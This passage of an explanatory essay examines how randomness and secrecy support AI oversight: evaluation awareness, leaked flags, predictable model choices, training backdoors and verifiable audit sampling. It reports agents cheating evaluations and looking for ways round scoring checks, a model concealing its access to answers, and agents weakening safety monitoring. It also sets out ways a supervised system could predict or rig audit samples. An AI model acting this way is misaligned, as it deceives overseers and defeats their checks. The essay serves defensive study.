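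However, the models rarely mentioned a test. The researchers collected 3,000 responses from each model to questions designed to measure honesty, and had another model look for signs of awareness of being tested. It found none in at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses. The internal pattern also poorly predicted which responses would contain such signs. The correlation was below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a pattern chosen at random.

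This doesn't prove that the models were concealing a belief. Benchmark questions and casual chats differ in style, and the pattern may partly reflect that difference even if the models concluded nothing from it. Still, the pattern has some connection to what models write, since when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened its test-like side, models wrote more statements about being in a test.

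The second kind of evidence concerns a much larger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's system card, gives results from the company's own examination of the model's internal activity. In about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was in a test. It also classified individual turns of the conversations:

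| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Words only | 0.8% |
| Internal signs and words | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs that the model suspected a test appeared in 6.8 percent of turns, and both these signs and a verbal mention appeared in only 0.3 percent. Someone reading only the text would have missed more than 95 percent of the turns with clear internal signs. But the internal method found no clear sign in most of the 1.1 percent of turns in which the model mentioned a test. Anthropic judged the overall rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour.

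Evaluators therefore have good reason to doubt a test result when the model says it suspects a test, but only weak reason to trust the result when it doesn't. That reason would become weaker still if developers trained models to stop mentioning tests, since models might still recognize tests without saying so. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

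### How developers respond

One response is to make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, produced test transcripts that the models they examined could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Li and colleagues reported much higher detection scores, probably in part because their collection included many standard benchmarks.

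Tests are hard to keep realistic because small details can reveal that they are tests. In April 2026 UK AISI described running an open-source agent on the institute's research platform in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can tell it is running on a testing institute's computers has a strong clue that it is being tested.

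Another response is to alter the model during the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests in which the company suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. If a model behaves worse when these are suppressed, its good behaviour in the ordinary test may have depended on recognising the test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes affected safety-related behaviour.

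This method requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. It can also damage the model. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, strong adjustments sometimes made one model return empty responses, so a change in behavior may come from damage rather than the model's beliefs.

Li and colleagues want developers to publish a detectability score next to each safety result, so that readers know how easily models could have recognised the test. The score would stop people from treating an obvious test and a realistic one as equally good evidence, though it would not fix the obvious test.

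### Leaked answers and default seeds

Withheld test answers can leak through training data or during the test itself. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly on public internet text collected up to May 2025, which could include any test questions and answers posted before then. Developers try to remove such material (decontamination). A model with web search can also look up answers, and the Opus 4.6 system card includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of difficult questions.

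Answers also leak in other ways. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cybersecurity skills. A system that benefits from a leak may not report it to its overseers. Anthropic lists a case in which Mythos Preview covered up its access to the correct answer.

Many cybersecurity tests use a flag, an arbitrary piece of data that a system must retrieve to prove it got past the target's defences. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in a July 2026 evaluation at OpenAI worked out how the secret flags were generated.

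METR, which evaluates AI systems, notes that the flags came from a default seed. Anyone who learns a default seed from one copy knows it for every copy, as with the default keys on routers.

Evaluators can fix this more easily than router manufacturers could, because flags are arbitrary and a new random seed generates a new set. Evaluators can't replace exam answers this way, because the correct answer to a chemistry question, for example, is fixed. If it leaks, somebody has to write a new question.

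### Should overseers publish their tests?

Publishing a test lets other people find its mistakes. Li and colleagues could improve on Needham's method because Needham's team had published it. Li's team dropped one of the five questions because it assumed that real requests always come from humans, so it misclassified those from automated systems. They also found that questions chosen to suit one model could perform little better than chance on another. Without publication, developers might have gone on comparing models with a measure that favoured some of them.

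Mistakes in test tasks can also affect how models behave. ExploitGym, the benchmark used in the July evaluation, unintentionally included tasks that were impossible to complete as specified. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Outside reviewers can find such mistakes only in tasks they can see.

The argument against publication is that a description of a test may end up in the training data of the next model, which could then recognise the test or others like it. Heidari and colleagues found that two models could already distinguish test prompts from real use after their initial training on large amounts of text, before anyone had trained them to act as assistants. This fits the idea that models learn what tests look like from ordinary text. It doesn't show that they learned this from published descriptions of tests,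 because an exam question looks different from a casual chat anyway.

Agents can also read about a test while taking it. METR found that agents in the July evaluation used the published ExploitGym paper to infer how OpenAI would score them. They expected OpenAI to check how they had obtained their flags, though METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Expecting a check didn't make the agents more honest, since they then looked for ways to get around it.

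Kerckhoffs's principle suggests a compromise in which overseers publish the method and keep secret only what they can replace. This works for random reviews, as it did for restaurant inspections, and for flags if the seed stays secret. It works less well for undisclosed tests, because a model could recognise the situation in a published scenario even after the names are changed.

Another compromise is to show the details to a few outsiders. In the Mythos 5 investigation, UK AISI and Anthropic let a small number of their researchers read the full transcripts, and agreed to share material with METR for an independent review. This allows outside criticism without adding the transcripts to anyone's training data, but everyone else has to trust the reviewers. That trust can be misplaced, as it was when expert members of the committee that standardised Dual_EC_DRBG knew about the possible back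 door and left it in.

The case for openness seems strongest for scoring methods, question designs and results, because errors in them can mislead everyone who relies on the test. It is weakest for the exact scenarios overseers plan to reuse. If models become better at recognising tests they have never seen, keeping those scenarios private will only delay the point at which models recognise them as tests.

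### How far the comparison with cryptography holds

Watermark keys, credentials and the seeds behind flags are all numbers with measurable entropy, so the lessons about keys apply to them directly.

The fact that something is a test has no such measure of strength. It answers a yes-or-no question, so it has at most one bit of entropy, and it has that much only if tests and real requests are equally common and nothing else gives the answer away. An evaluator can't lengthen it to 128 bits. Every clue in the wording, the files or the time of day can reduce the uncertainty further, and nobody can list all the clues a model might notice.

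The strength of this secret also depends on how capable the reader is. A random 128-bit key takes as many guesses for a clever attacker as for a stupid one, if the cipher is sound. By contrast, the oldest Anthropic model in Li and colleagues' study scored 0.76 at sorting the test transcripts, and the newest scored 0.89 on the same transcripts. An evaluator who measures how well today's models detect a test still doesn't know how well next year's will.

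Some oversight secrets can work with far less entropy than a cryptographic key needs. If reviewers read a random 1 percent of actions, a system that guesses an action will go unread is right 99 percent of the time, so the min-entropy of each choice to read or skip is only about 0.014 bits. A key this easy to guess would be worthless, because an attacker can keep guessing in private. But a system that takes 50 harmful actions has to guess right on all 50, because each wrong guess puts a harmful action in front of a reviewer.

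Recovering from a leak is often harder in AI oversight than in cryptography. Debian's users could generate new keys, and an attacker couldn't use the old keys to work out the new ones. But a model that has learned what a kind of test looks like may recognise the next test of that kind, and so may every copy of the model.

Training can also produce behaviour that exploits a leak without anyone intending it, whereas the cryptographic comparison suggests an attacker who wants to learn the secret. Developers often train a model by rewarding good answers, which makes similar answers more likely in future. Suppose they reward careful work on practice tasks, and every practice task ends with the same stock phrase. A model that is always careful and a model that is careful only when it sees the phrase will get the same rewards. If other parts of training reward speed, the second model may do better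 overall. It will then pass every test that contains the phrase and work carelessly for real users, without any concept of a test or wish to deceive.

There is some evidence that ordinary training can encourage models to think about how they are being judged. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who found that OpenAI's o3 developed such reasoning during training meant only to improve its abilities. Anthropic also checked Mythos Preview's training transcripts for unspoken awareness of the grader.

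Unlike Eddie Tipton, who had to plan his lottery fraud, a model trained on tasks with a telltale phrase can distort test results without a plan, because its developers have already rewarded it for responding to the phrase. Even if an investigation correctly found that the model did not mean to deceive anyone, the test results would still be wrong.

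## Could an AI system shape the randomness used to oversee it?

An AI system could shape this randomness by supplying the numbers itself, by writing the code that draws them, or by affecting the random numbers used in training. In experiments, language models often choose predictably when asked to choose at random. Researchers have proved that whoever controls the randomness in training can hide a back door in some kinds of model. None of this work describes an AI system altering a source of randomness that its overseers use. In OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, agents worked out how the secret flags had been generated from a default seed, but they predicted the numbers rather than changing them.

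### Passwords from a language model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and separate software uses random numbers to draw a token according to those probabilities. Even if the random number generator is sound, the software will nearly always draw a token that the model has given a probability of 99 percent.

*Vibe Password Generation*, a 2026 study by the security company Irregular, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The 50 requests produced only 30 different passwords, one of which came up 18 times. Six characters appeared in all 50 passwords, and no password used the same character twice. Among truly random 16-character passwords drawn from the 70 characters that Irregular counted, only about one in six would have no repeated characters.

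A favourite with a 36 percent share gives a min-entropy of:

−log₂ 0.36 ≈ 1.5 bits

Fifty requests is a small sample, so the favourite's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 50 percent. That would put the min-entropy between 1 and 2 bits, far below the 13.3 bits of a randomly drawn four-digit PIN.

Irregular's own estimates are higher because they use Shannon entropy. For Claude, Irregular measured how much the characters varied at each position and added up the results, which came to 27 bits, compared with 98 for a random password of the same length. The true figure is probably lower than 27 because characters at different positions were correlated. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Irregular used the probabilities the model assigned while writing a single 20-character password. These gave about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random password, and one character was 99.7 percent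 certain. Someone who knew the model's probabilities could guess such a password in about a million attempts.

Several password strength meters, including the one in the password manager KeePass, rated a password from Claude at about 100 bits, which was far too high. A meter checks only the finished password, for things like length, variety and dictionary words. It can't detect that the model gives the same password to a third of the people who ask. Similarly, the customer whose bank gave everyone the PIN 7294 couldn't tell from the PIN alone that everyone else had it too.

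Raising the temperature, a setting that changes how strongly the drawing software favours likely tokens, didn't stop Claude from repeating a password. The most common password appeared in all ten requests at a temperature of zero, and still appeared in two of ten at a temperature of 1, the highest Claude allowed. At temperature T, the software raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 therefore leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and users couldn't go higher to flatten them. A temperature of 2, for example, would change probabilities of 90 and 10 percent to 75 and 25 percent.

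The main test ran at 0.7. A coding agent that wrote the test scripts had chosen that value, and the researchers didn't notice at first.

Coding agents can run other programs, so they can easily get a password from a proper generator. Whether they did so depended on the model and the wording:

- Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually called a secure generator when asked to "generate" a password, but made one up when asked to "suggest" one. Google's Gemini-CLI behaved similarly.
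- Claude Code with the older Opus 4.5 usually made up the password itself.
- OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes called a generator and sometimes made up what it described as a "strong random password".

Agents also created passwords without being asked, for example while setting up a database. Some agents often generated the password properly when asked for a "secure" database server, but might not when the request left out that word. Irregular searched GitHub for character patterns typical of particular models and found dozens of matches.

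### Choosing what to inspect

Predictable choices matter more directly when a model decides what to check. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested such a case in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026). They told a model that it was a security patrol and had to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit its habits. They repeated the request 1,024 times.

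An attacker who has studied the patrol's habits will pick the server it inspects least. If the patrol inspects every server equally often, the attack succeeds 75 percent of the time. With Gemini 3 Flash choosing which server to inspect, it would have succeeded 96.6 percent of the time, and with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, 99.9 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one server in 70 percent of its calls and another in nearly all the rest.

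The difference grows with repetition. Ten attacks in a row would all escape a uniformly random patrol with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent. If the attacker always chose the server that Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected least, all ten would escape about 99 percent of the time. An overseer who asks a model to "pick some transcripts at random" could have the same problem. A supervised system built on the same model might be able to predict the selections without studying the reviewer, since the two could share the same biases.

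Simpler requests also produce strong favourites. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked one model for several kinds of random value, 200 times each. When told not to pick 42, its favourite number, the model chose 37 in 52 percent of calls. The table gives the min-entropy of some of these choices.

| Request | Share of the favourite answer | Min-entropy (bits) | If every answer were equally likely (bits) |
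|---|---|---|---|
| A password (Claude Opus 4.6) | 36% | 1.5 | 98 |
| One of four servers (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 70% | 0.5 | 2 |
| A whole number from 1 to 100 | 78% (42) | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| A whole number from 1 to 10 | 97% (7) | 0.04 | 3.3 |
| A coin flip | 85% (heads) | 0.2 | 1 |

A model's statement that it chose at random is poor evidence that it did. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, examined cases where models had to choose between two options and described their choice as random. Most of the models still tended to favour one option.

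### How training narrows the choice

Much of this predictability seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor, called a base model, into an assistant that follows instructions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) compared 15 openly available base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Ansari calculated the probability that each model gave to every number, so small samples did not affect the results. Other researchers had mostly asked models for a number many times and counted the answers.

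Instruction tuning made the choice less even in all 15 pairs. Ansari measured unevenness as the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30, tuning raised this share from 0.135 to 0.966 in Google's Gemma 3 4B, almost the maximum possible. When Ansari began the model's reply with "Answer:", it gave nearly all the probability to 17.

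Unlike the base models, the tuned models also avoided round numbers. They almost never chose the lowest or highest number allowed. People have similar habits. Ansari cites surveys in which 28 percent of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9, apparently because it looked spontaneous. The lack of repeated characters in Claude's passwords may reflect the same preference for answers that look random.

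These models were fairly small, and the 15 pairs are not fully independent because many of the models share a developer. But Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in two models when they asked for a digit. In Qwen3-8B, the most likely digit had a probability of 13.5 percent in the base version and 66 percent in the tuned version.

It is unclear whether more capable models do worse. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that, among eight models, the stronger ones produced less varied digits, but the relationship was not statistically significant when either of two particular models was removed.

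### Can models learn to choose evenly?

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models chose almost uniformly when asked for a random four-digit PIN. But the results could depend heavily on language. Kimi K2.5 chose fairly evenly among the whole numbers from −10 to 10 when prompted in English, but its choices collapsed completely in Chinese.

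Training can help too. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to generate numbers from known probability distributions. The models' error on distributions they had not practised typically fell by a factor of two to four. The training sometimes made them worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

Prompting is another option. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes prompting a model to write a random-looking string and then calculate its choice from it. With highly capable models, this brought the choices close to the requested odds.

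Better-balanced choices are useful for simulations or for varying the position of the right answer in a quiz. They don't make a model a safe source of randomness for its own oversight, because balanced choices can still be visible to the model or under its control. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes another way to reduce bias, warns that its method is not a cryptographically secure generator.

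Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models could not choose evenly on their own, but could reliably convert a random number supplied from outside into a choice with the right odds if the conversion was not too complicated. A more promising approach is therefore to have someone else supply the random number and check the conversion.

### Code that draws the numbers

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. That code can include the programs that select transcripts for review or generate the seeds for secret flags. A model that writes such a program chooses where the random numbers come from, though not the numbers themselves.

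The evidence on how well models handle this is mixed, and much of it concerns old models. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined code from real ChatGPT conversations held in 2023 and 2024. It concluded that the code was often not secure enough and that users rarely asked about its security. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) used an automated tool to look for insufficiently random values in Python code written by people and by three AI models. The tool flagged between 1,272 and 2,045 cases in each of the four sets of code, so the human and AI counts differed by less than a factor of two.

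*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 12 Java security programming tasks. Of the programs that compiled and used the required functions, 36.6 percent misused a security function, but none did so in the task of generating secure random numbers. The mistakes were concentrated in tasks that needed several security decisions at once, such as deriving a key from a password, storing keys or setting up a secure connection. The model could evidently call a sound generator, but the paper also counts fixed keys and hard-coded passwords as misuses, and a sound generator cannot prevent those if the program never calls it.

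Specific warnings helped considerably. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 descriptions of known mistakes, they found none of those mistakes in the 1,016 valid programs it wrote. The test was easy in one respect, because the warnings described the same mistakes the researchers were looking for. The model wrote each program in one attempt, whereas coding agents can normally run and correct their code.

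AI-written code is not clearly worse than human code overall. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) counted about 10 automated warnings per thousand lines of AI code, compared with 13.6 for human code. The rates of high-risk warnings were similar, and the AI code contained fewer hardcoded secrets, such as passwords.

None of these studies covered programs that choose audit samples. Ordinary, correct code can be unsuitable for this task if it makes the sample predictable. For example, researchers often give a program a fixed seed so that others can reproduce an experiment exactly. If a coding agent does the same in an audit program, anyone who can read the program can work out the sample in advance.

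An agent with access to the oversight software could also weaken it in other ways. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

### Back doors hidden in training

Training a model also uses many random numbers, for example to set the model's starting values and the order of its training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked what a dishonest trainer could do by controlling these numbers.

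"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model will do well when the bank tests its accuracy on past applications. But the company has kept a secret key that it can use to change any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

For some simple kinds of model, the company can run the bank's training procedure exactly as specified, on the bank's data, and tamper only with the random numbers. The bank may examine every number in the finished model, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can tell the model from one trained honestly, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, only the person who holds the secret can tell the tampered numbers from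 ordinary ones.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains why it matters whether an auditor can only submit inputs and read the answers, or has the complete model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can hide a back door from the first kind of auditor in any type of model, though this involves changing the model and not just its random numbers. Their proof for an auditor who sees everything covers only networks with a single hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that Goldwasser's team did not test that construction on any real architecture.

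*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended the result to a class of networks with many layers. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. The guarantee is also stronger, because the honest and tampered models are statistically so similar that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The trainer can use the secret to find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same.

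Bogdanov and colleagues also showed that, in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can manipulate the model even more effectively than the person who holds it. Their own back door gives its owner a provable advantage.

These results don't show that anyone has hidden such a back door in a commercial language model. The network in the 2026 paper needs a random first layer that stays fixed during training, along with limits on the other layers. The experiments used small images of clothing. Bogdanov and colleagues mention earlier work that covers language models, but that work relies on a cryptographic technique that is still far too inefficient to use.

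The dishonest trainer in all these papers is a person or a company. An AI system that wrote and ran the training code for its successor would have similar access, so the mathematics would apply to it too, within the same limits.

### A defence that depends on sound noise

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to a model's inputs as one way to disable a back door without finding it. The method resembles randomised smoothing, a common defence against inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

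Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. It also calculates a radius, which says how much someone could change the input without changing that answer:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 for a model that gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and 0.58 if the split is 99 to 1.

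The formula works only if the noise follows a bell curve of the stated strength. If the noise is weaker than the user thinks, more copies will get the same answer, and the radius will be too large.

*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) tested this by slightly altering a widely used random number generator. The strongest alteration overstated the radius by as much as 81 times, and more than doubled it for 18 percent of the images compared. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so a user watching only accuracy would not have noticed.

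Three of NIST's statistical tests reliably detected every version of the altered generators when the researchers ran them on a million bits. The paper says that the tests failed to detect the generators, which is true of short samples. Subtler versions were harder to detect and did less damage. One that overstated the radius by up to six times passed a standard check for bell-curve noise on 5,000 samples.

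Dahiya and colleagues wanted new standards for machine learning, because a generator suitable for cryptography can still produce the wrong noise if the conversion of its output into a bell curve goes wrong. A follow-up by Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), *One RNG to Rule Them All*, found that popular machine-learning software still had no common policy on randomness. Some programs took their seed from the clock or a fixed piece of text. Differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the people in a dataset, needs a cryptographically secure generator, but some programs used ordinary ones for it.

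Prabhu and colleagues built a tool, RNGGuard, that finds calls to random functions in a program and replaces the unsafe ones. In tests on the PyTorch library, replacing them according to fixed rules slowed the program moderately, and continuously testing the random numbers slowed it much more.

### Accident, side effect and intent

An audit sample can be predictable for different reasons. A coding agent may accidentally copy a fixed seed from an example program. A model may keep picking the same few transcripts because instruction tuning unintentionally narrowed its choices. Or a system may deliberately choose a sample that leaves out its own misconduct. The overseer could see the same clean report in all three cases.

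Whatever the reason, the main remedy is for overseers to take the random numbers from a source that the supervised system can neither influence nor read in advance, and to keep control of the program that uses them. Irregular similarly advises developers to rely mainly on technical controls that stop or override passwords agents make up, though developers can also tell agents to use a secure generator. For training, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it sampled them correctly, or that several independent servers generate them together. They warn that these measures work best when the trainer provides only computing power. A customer who also relies on the trainer's expertise may have no agreed procedure to check the training against.

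Simpler fixes, such as clearer instructions or extra training, may be enough when a model chooses badly by mistake, but they don't prevent deliberate manipulation. A system seeking a particular sample could call a properly working random number generator repeatedly and report only the result it was seeking. The lottery insider and Ethereum's validators had comparable opportunities to influence a draw.

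The reason the randomness was flawed still matters once the source is secure. If a fixed seed was an accident, overseers have to correct one program and search for copies of it. If training caused the problem, other models trained in the same way may have it too. If the system acted deliberately, overseers also have to review the other code it wrote and the earlier reports that depended on its samples.

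## Which defences carry over to AI oversight?

Cryptographers and election officials have developed defences against most of the failures described so far. The defences that protect a random draw work for AI oversight with little change. Protecting a fact, such as whether a request is a test, is much harder because most of these defences hide or replace a number.

### Closing the list before the draw

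An audit sample is useless if someone can change the records after learning which ones the auditors will open. Colorado's election officials prevent this by finishing the list of ballots before drawing the sample. Each county must upload its list and a hash of it by the 10th day after the election. The state chooses the random seed for drawing the sample at a public meeting on the 13th day, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025).

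At the November 2025 meeting, people rolled 20 ten-sided dice, one for each digit of a random seed, and got 54023377576816319259. *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (Colorado Department of State, 2025) explains that civil servants enter this seed into an open-source program that selects the ballots each county will examine. Orange County, California, has a similar procedure. Its page *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* says members of the public help roll the dice and observers can reproduce the sample.

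An overseer could choose 100 of a month's 10,000 transcripts in the same way:

1. A logging program closes the list, and the overseer publishes its hash. Nobody knows how to construct a second list with the same hash, so the overseer can't swap a transcript later without detection. Cryptographers call such a value a commitment, because it fixes a choice without revealing it.
2. At an open meeting, several people roll 20 ten-sided dice. There are 10²⁰ possible results, so the seed has log₂ 10²⁰, or about 66, bits of entropy.
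3. A published program hashes the seed together with the list's hash and each transcript's number, and picks the 100 transcripts with the lowest results.
4. The overseer publishes the seed. Anyone can now run the program and see which 100 transcripts the reviewers should have read.

Sixty-six bits is enough for the seed, though too few for a key, because an attacker has nothing to test guesses against before the dice are rolled, and the seed becomes public afterwards. There are about 2⁸⁰³ possible samples of 100 transcripts from 10,000, and the seed can produce only a tiny fraction of them. This does no harm because each transcript still has a 1 percent chance of selection and nobody knows in advance which ones the program will pick.

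The list of transcripts must be final before anyone generates the random seed for the sample. A system that knew the seed while it could still edit the list could keep making trivial edits until the sample missed every harmful transcript. If 50 transcripts are harmful, a random sample of 100 misses them all about 60 percent of the time, so the system would need fewer than two attempts on average.

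A company that wants a clean report could do something similar by drawing several samples in private and publishing the best one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* calculates the effect for a sample of 100 from 1,000 records, ten of them bad. A single sample misses all ten bad records 35 percent of the time, but the best of five misses them all 88 percent of the time.

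NoCherry, the scheme proposed in that paper, allows only one draw. The company and the auditor agree on a name for the audit, and the company registers its commitment under that name with several independent servers. An honest server rejects a second commitment under the same name. The auditor later retrieves the registered commitment from the servers, so the company can't abandon a bad draw and blame a technical fault. If the company can't produce a selected record, that record counts as a failure. This works as long as at least one of the servers the auditor requires is honest. NoCherry has so far run only in a local test.

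None of this helps with records that never reached the list. If a supervised system writes its own log and leaves out all 50 harmful transcripts, even a fair draw can only pick from the 9,950 harmless ones. Before the draw, Colorado's counties check that the number of electronic ballot records equals the number of paper ballots on the list. Overseers need a similar count from equipment that the supervised system can't alter. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes a secure log of this kind, in a setup where no message may leave the data centre unless it answers a recorded request.

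Election auditors can also promise more than AI auditors can. They set a risk limit, the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong result uncorrected. In one common type of audit, the Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) cap it at 5 percent for statewide contests. Such a limit makes sense because a full hand count would settle who won. AI auditors have no equivalent way to settle whether a system behaved well, since reviewers may read a harmful transcript without recognising the harm.

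### Randomness from a public beacon

Dice work for a monthly audit, but a company that reviews transcripts every hour needs a faster source of randomness. With a randomness beacon, the auditor can announce in advance which future value they will use to pick the sample, such as the first one published after noon.

NIST wants its beacon to keep auditors from biasing their selections and the people they audit from knowing those selections early. The beacon signs each value and includes a hash of the previous one, so NIST can't quietly change an old value. But users still have to trust NIST not to choose a value or look at it in advance, which some may be reluctant to do after Dual_EC_DRBG.

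Another beacon, drand, spreads this trust across a group of organisations called the League of Entropy. Each member holds a share of a private key that nobody holds in full. Every few seconds, the members use their shares to sign the current round number. Once enough of them have signed, anyone can combine the pieces into a complete signature, whose hash is the random value. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the signature depends only on the key and the message, so the result is the same whichever members take part. Unlike an Ethereum validator, a member therefore can't change the value by withholding its piece.

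Requiring more signatures makes collusion harder but makes the beacon easier to stop. In a network of 20 members that needs 11 signatures, any 11 could conspire to compute future values, and any 10 could stop the beacon by dropping out.

A beacon also allows manipulation if the auditor hasn't decided in advance how to use its value. Brandão (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, points out that public randomness must be paired with a precisely specified deterministic procedure. Suppose an auditor doesn't say beforehand whether the program will sort transcripts by date or by customer, or whether it will number them from zero or one. The auditor can then choose among four samples after seeing the beacon's value.

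A supervised system with internet access can read a beacon as soon as anyone else can. This is harmless if the records are already closed, but it means overseers can't use beacon values for anything that must stay secret, such as test flags, or to choose today which of tomorrow's actions they will review. However, because the drand beacon publishes a new value every three seconds, they could record a proposed action, hold it briefly, and use the next value to decide whether a person reviews it before it happens.

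### Contributors who commit first

Overseers who don't want to depend on one beacon can combine several sources. But if the restaurant owner hears the inspectorate's number before choosing one, the owner can pick a number that avoids a visit. To prevent this, each contributor first publishes a commitment to a number and reveals the number only after all the commitments are public. The combined result is unpredictable if at least one contributor chose at random and kept the number private until all the commitments were public. NIST's beacon format includes such a commitment so that users can safely combine beacons.

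The hidden value has to be hard to guess. If the owner publishes the hash of a number from 0 to 3, the inspectorate can hash all four numbers and see which one matches, much as an attacker could list all of Debian's keys. Adding 128 random bits to the number before hashing it prevents this.

Commitments don't stop a contributor from refusing to reveal its value. Overseers can respond to a missing contribution by reviewing everything, just as the inspectorate could visit whenever the owner claimed to have lost an envelope. They can also leave the supervised system out of the draw, since oversight doesn't require its contribution.

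Independent contributors may be harder to find. Three machines that run the same faulty library can all produce guessable numbers, and different AI models can share habits. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked models whether to join a group task that needed only some of them. Each model saw the same set of random-looking identifiers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and two of Google's Gemini models gave matching answers 91 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent expected from independent choices.

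The researchers hadn't asked for random choices in that experiment. In a later one, they told each model to choose randomly and independently of the others. When four copies of Sol saw the same identifier, all four still made the same choice 61 percent of the time, compared with an expected 18 percent. An overseer who combines "random" choices from several models may therefore get little more entropy than one model provides.

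### Values that leave nobody a choice

Deriving Dual_EC_DRBG's Q from a published text by a fixed rule would have kept the NSA from learning d. It could also have exposed the intruder who replaced Q at Juniper, a case Checkoway and colleagues studied, because the new Q would not have matched a published derivation.

A designer could still try many texts and keep one that gives a convenient result. Trying a million texts lets them choose about 20 bits of the result. Using a number that doesn't exist yet, such as next week's winning lottery number, prevents this.

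*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) suggests using a lottery result to generate test questions for an AI model. The developer must finish the model before the draw, so that the model can't be trained on the questions. In the simplest version, the model's owner runs all the questions and reports every result, and the auditor reruns a random sample. If the owner overstates the score by one percentage point, at least 1 percent of the reported results must be false. Checking 300 reported results will find a false one about 95 percent of the time. An auditor working alone would need about 10,000 questions to measure the score that precisely.

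A program has to generate the questions, and Couteau and colleagues concede that evaluators rarely care about a model's performance on generated data for its own sake. The model may also recognise the questions as a test.

Signing software can also remove the free choice of nonce by calculating each one instead of drawing it at random. RFC 6979, an internet specification from 2013, describes how to do this for DSA. But outsiders can't check that a device follows the rule, because the check requires the private key.

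A verifiable random function solves that problem. For each input, the holder of a private key can calculate exactly one output, which looks random to everyone else. The holder can also produce a proof that the output is correct, which anyone can check with the matching public key. The signatures that Ethereum uses for RANDAO have these properties. According to eth2book, Ethereum's designers had earlier considered a clumsier method, in which each validator would hash a secret number thousands of times, publish the last result as a commitment, and reveal one earlier result with each block.

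An overseer could publish a public key in January and use the private key and each transcript's number to decide whether to read that transcript. The supervised system couldn't predict these decisions. In December the overseer could publish proofs of these decisions, so that outsiders could check that reviewers hadn't skipped awkward transcripts. A beacon alone can't keep the selection secret until December.

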